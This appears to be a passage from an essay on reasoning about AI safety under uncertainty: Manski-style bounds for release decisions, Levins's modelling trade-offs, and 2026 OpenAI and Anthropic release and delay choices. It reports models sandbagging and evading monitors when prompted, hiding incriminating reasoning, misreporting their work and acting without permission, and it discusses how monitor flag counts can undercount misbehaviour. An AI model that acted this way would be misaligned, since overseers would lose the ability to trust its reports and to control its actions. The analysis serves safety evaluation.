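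Replacing one assumption can also undermine another. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market decide how much approval an action gets, because its traders might predict outcomes better than a single overseer. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. The better forecaster would make the training less safe, and the theorem about incentives would not reveal the problem, because the agent would still have no incentive to control its own later rewards.

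## When a weak conclusion is enough to act on

Developers often have to decide whether to release an AI system before anyone can replace the doubtful assumptions about it. They only need to know which option is better, and they can sometimes work that out even if all they have is a wide range of possible failure rates.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose that releasing the system with the missing test logs is worth 1 − 20f, where f is its overall failure rate, and holding it back is worth 0. Releasing it is then better if it fails less than 5% of the time. If 90% of runs were logged and 2% of those failed, f is between 1.8% and 11.8%, so the value of releasing it is between −1.36 and 0.64.

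If we were willing to assign probabilities to the failure rates in this range, we could choose the option with the higher expected value. Manski also describes two rules for people who can't credibly assign them. One is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 for holding and −1.36 for release, so under this rule, we hold.

The *minimax-regret* rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse we do than if we had known the failure rate. The maximum regret is 1.36 if we release (when the rate turns out to be 11.8%) and 0.64 if we hold (when it turns out to be 1.8%), so again we hold.

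Better logging changes the answer, even if the failure rate among logged runs stays at 2%:

| Runs logged | Possible failure rate | Value of release | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8% to 11.8% | −1.36 to 0.64 | Hold | Hold |
| 95% | 1.9% to 6.9% | −0.38 to 0.62 | Hold | Release |
| 97% | 1.94% to 4.94% | 0.01 to 0.61 | Release | Release |

With 97% of runs logged, releasing the system is better than holding it at every failure rate in the range. We can therefore decide without assuming anything about the missing runs or choosing between the rules, even though we still don't know whether the system fails 2% of the time or nearly 5%.

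When 95% is logged, the choice of rule matters. Maximin ignores the 0.62 we might give up by holding. Manski prefers minimax regret because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. He accepts that both rules make a choice reasonable but not optimal.

We can also work backwards from the decision to the weakest assumption that would settle it. With 90% of runs logged, releasing the system is the better choice if fewer than 32% of the unlogged runs fail, since 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. So we only have to assume that unlogged runs fail less than 16 times as often as logged ones, which is much easier to believe than that the two resemble each other. Even this weaker assumption is false if the logger goes down whenever the system crashes.

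Even the 97% case relies on assumptions unrelated to the missing runs. It assumes that future use will resemble the tests. If just 1% of future use is unlike anything tested, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 5.9%, and release might not be worthwhile. It also assumes a value for the loss from a failure. If that loss is 21 instead of 20, release is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below about 4.8%. Manski also concedes that these methods start from a list of possible states of the world and don't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of.

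For a system nobody has built, the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so release could be worth anything from 1 to −19. Under both rules, the decision is still to hold. But that decision comes entirely from the benefits and harms we assumed, because a bound of 0% to 100% doesn't rule anything out.

### Releasing to some of the users

Developers can also release a system to only some of its users. Manski proves that someone who follows the minimax-regret rule and doesn't know which of two treatments is better should give each to part of the population. With 90% of runs logged, this means releasing the system to 32% of users, which is the share of the range from 1.8% to 11.8% that lies below 5%. The maximum regret falls from 0.64 to about 0.44. (A follower of maximin would still hold completely.)

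This calculation assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, so that releasing to a third of users does a third of the harm. That may be roughly true of a chatbot that gives bad recipe advice, but not of a system that can attack computer networks, because one malicious user may be enough to do most of the damage. For the system nobody has built, the same formula gives a release rate of 5% of users, which would be reckless if a single failure could be catastrophic.

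A partial release also provides evidence, and Manski suggests revising the share as results come in. But more runs from the same faulty logger don't narrow the range, so the share stays at 32% if logged runs keep failing at the same rate.

Manski's planner also chooses people at random, so that the results are evidence about everyone else. AI companies often start with customers they trust. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the purpose was to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to stagger a release, but a model's behaviour with selected organisations is weak evidence of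 what the general public will do with it.

### What a result is worth by the time someone needs it

A theorem may have to wait years before anyone can use it, and its assumptions may fail in the meantime. Let q be the chance that they hold when someone needs the result, and b the benefit of relying on it if they do. Let c be the cost of false assurance, which is the harm that follows when people rely on a result whose assumptions have failed. A simple estimate of the result's usefulness is then

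qb − (1 − q)c.

As an illustration, a strong result might have a 0.3 chance of applying, with a benefit of 10 if it applies and a loss of 4 if people rely on it when it doesn't. Its expected value is then 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. A weak result with a 0.95 chance of applying, a benefit of 1 and no loss has an expected value of 0.95. But if people can always detect that the strong result's assumptions have failed before they rely on it, they avoid the loss, and its expected value rises to 3. Catching just over a quarter of the failures is enough to make the strong result the better one.

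This comparison is fragile. Even with no check, the strong result comes out better if its chance of applying is 0.36 instead of 0.3, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within six percentage points. The comparison also favors the weak result by assuming it does no harm, but people misread weak results. Someone might take the proof that a MONA agent has no incentive to control its later rewards to mean that the agent is safe.

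The model is more helpful for thinking about time. Suppose the strong result's assumptions have an 80% chance of surviving each year and the weak result's have a 99% chance, with the same benefits and costs as before:

| Years until someone needs it | Strong, no check | Strong, failures detected | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −2.5 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

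The strong result is better for four years if there is no check, and for ten years if people can detect failures. A theorist who expects dangerous AI within two years therefore has good reason to assume that developers will keep using roughly today's training methods. Someone preparing for AI in 2050 has much less reason to assume this.

However, assumptions fail because people change how they build AI, and fast progress could fit two years of change into one. The strong result would then keep its lead for two years instead of four. So expecting dangerous AI soon is not enough to justify strong assumptions if the reason for expecting it is that AI is about to change a great deal.

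### Generality, realism and precision

Biologists have argued about a similar choice since the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how to model populations when genes, age, other species and a changing environment all matter at once. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations, with too many parameters to measure. Computers couldn't solve them, and even if they could, the solution would mean nothing to us. Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together, and described three strategies that each give up one of them.

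Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few things that affect their fish in the short term and make precise, testable predictions. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They write general equations that leave out complications such as time lags, and hope that the errors cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. For example, he assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and accepted that his predictions would be inequalities.

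Alignment theory has rough counterparts to all three of Levins's strategies. A conformal margin calibrated on one model's errors is precise and realistic but covers only that model. AIXI is general and precise but unlike any real agent. Causal influence diagrams, which use arrows but no numbers, are close to the strategy Levins favoured.

Every model is partly false, so Levins wanted to know which conclusions depend on the false parts. He studied a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models all led to the same result, he called it a *robust theorem*, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions.

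His example of a fragile result is that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard growth equation, but adding predators can reverse it. If an environment can support K animals, the growth rate is r, and predators remove a fraction p at each step, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 100 and p = 0.1, the population is 50 when r = 0.2 and 80 when r = 0.5, so the faster-growing species has the larger population.

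The theorems about power-seeking are less robust in this sense than they may seem. Theorists have reached related conclusions with different mathematics, but their models are not independent, since each treats some set of possibilities symmetrically. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of an agent's goals, Tarsney uses distributions of goals that treat all outcomes alike, and Krakovna and Kramar pick a goal at random from those compatible with training. The agreement among these models suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on details such as whether rewards add up over time, but it doesn't support the symmetry assumption, which Thorstad disputes.

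### Whether the trade-off is necessary

According to *A strategy to what end?*, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober complained in 1993 that Levins had neither defined his three qualities nor shown that they conflict. They defined a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it accounts for more variables known to have an effect. On these definitions, adding a variable could improve a model in every respect, because the model still covers all the old cases if the new term can be zero.

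Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in all three ways at once. The trade-off appears only when a model is so good that no change improves one quality without making another worse. He also rejected the definition of realism. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic. Replacing that variable with zinc and magnesium gives the model more variables, but it then wrongly leaves out nitrogen.

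The history of the world-model theorem fits this reply well. Cifuentes could weaken the original competence assumption and still get a sharper estimate because the first proof had left room for improvement. Extending the theorem to agents that randomise then made the estimate less precise.

John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg's *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009) distinguishes the actual systems that a model applies to from the possible ones. Suppose one model says that a population grows by exactly 2% a year and another says that it grows by between 1% and 3%. The first applies to fewer possible populations, but if every real population happens to grow by 2%, it still applies to all of them. In the same way, a strong assumption about AI does no harm if every system that developers build satisfies it. Theorists who make weak assumptions give up some precision to cover more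 possible systems, because they don't know which ones developers will build.

In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Jay Odenbaugh attributes Levins's trade-off partly to severe human limitations. Collin Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have neglected the practical trade-offs that modellers face. If Levins's trade-off depends partly on what people can manage, better tools should change it.

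### When proofs are cheap

AI has recently become very good at mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. This mostly removes one difficulty Levins listed, which was solving the equations. Someone still has to measure the parameters, and a correct solution may mean nothing to the people who need it.

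Theorists can now ask an AI to drop each assumption of a theorem in turn, and to look for a counterexample whenever the proof fails. Improvements like the one Cifuentes found should become routine, so fewer theorems will be weaker than their assumptions allow. Theorists will then face Levins's trade-off more often, and will have to decide which assumptions are worth making. A proof can't settle that, because whether an assumption is true depends on the particular AI system.

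Faster proofs also weaken one argument for assuming little. If a theorem takes five years to prove, theorists have to guess what AI will be like in five years, and weak assumptions make the theorem more likely to apply if they guess wrong. If it takes a day, they can wait until developers have built a system and then prove something about it. In the table above, they would move from the five-year row towards the one-year row, where the strong result is worth about seven times as much as the weak one. Weak results would still be useful for decisions made before the system exists, such as whether to train it.

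AI also creates more opportunity for abuse. Manski warns that researchers can reach unwarranted certainty by choosing assumptions that produce the conclusion they wanted. Anyone can now ask an AI for dozens of sets of assumptions that imply a system is safe, each with a proof that passes a proof checker, and publish whichever set sounds most reasonable.

Honest researchers could use the same ability to look for robust theorems. Suppose they prove that a system is safe from ten different sets of assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The system is safe if even one set is true, so if the sets are independent, the probability that it is safe is at least 89%. But if all ten sets include the premise that the system behaves the same whether or not people are testing it, and that premise has a 30% chance of being true, the theorems together can't support a probability above 30%.

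### What the decisions of autumn 2026 rested on

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained their main release and delay decisions in autumn 2026 by citing tests and standards, not theorems or proved bounds. Some of the conclusions they acted on were nevertheless weak.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, Axios reports, after determining that the model's hacking abilities *could* reach the level the company calls "critical". A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had concluded only that the model might reach this level, but that was enough to justify waiting, because a short delay would do much less harm than such a model could.

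Releasing the model required more evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra reached the critical level. It describes stronger safeguards, including better resistance to misuse and monitoring of all external use that involves tools. It also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

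A flag count covers only the misbehaviour that monitors catch. In a made-up example, Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80% of cases, so it gets 80 flags. Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80%, Astra has misbehaved 50 times, but if they now catch only 40%, it has misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. As with the unlogged runs, concluding that Astra behaves better requires an assumption about the uncaught cases.

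OpenAI's tests give some reason to question that assumption. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. This evidence makes a large drop in detection during ordinary work less likely, but doesn't quantify it.

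Halving the failure rate may not be enough. If a more capable model does twice as much damage each time it fails, the expected damage per task stays the same. To act on a comparison with an earlier model, a developer also has to assume that the earlier model was safe enough.

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives better evidence for holding it back than for releasing it. At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.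 OpenAI didn't need to know how often this would happen in public use. A worse model isn't acceptable if the predecessor was only just acceptable, and if the predecessor was much safer than it needed to be, OpenAI lost one release by being cautious.

Anthropic couldn't test its next model when it decided to delay the start of training from November to January, because the model didn't exist yet. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies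 are rarely more than a few months apart.

This resembles a minimax-regret decision because Amodei weighs what the company loses by waiting against what might go wrong if it doesn't wait. But the passage gives no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below the new standard Anthropic was or whether six weeks is enough to reach it.

The delay also relies on an assumption about what kind of problem alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. More time and more staff are the right remedy if Amodei is right, but six weeks of doing familiar work more carefully won't be enough if nobody yet knows how to align the next model.
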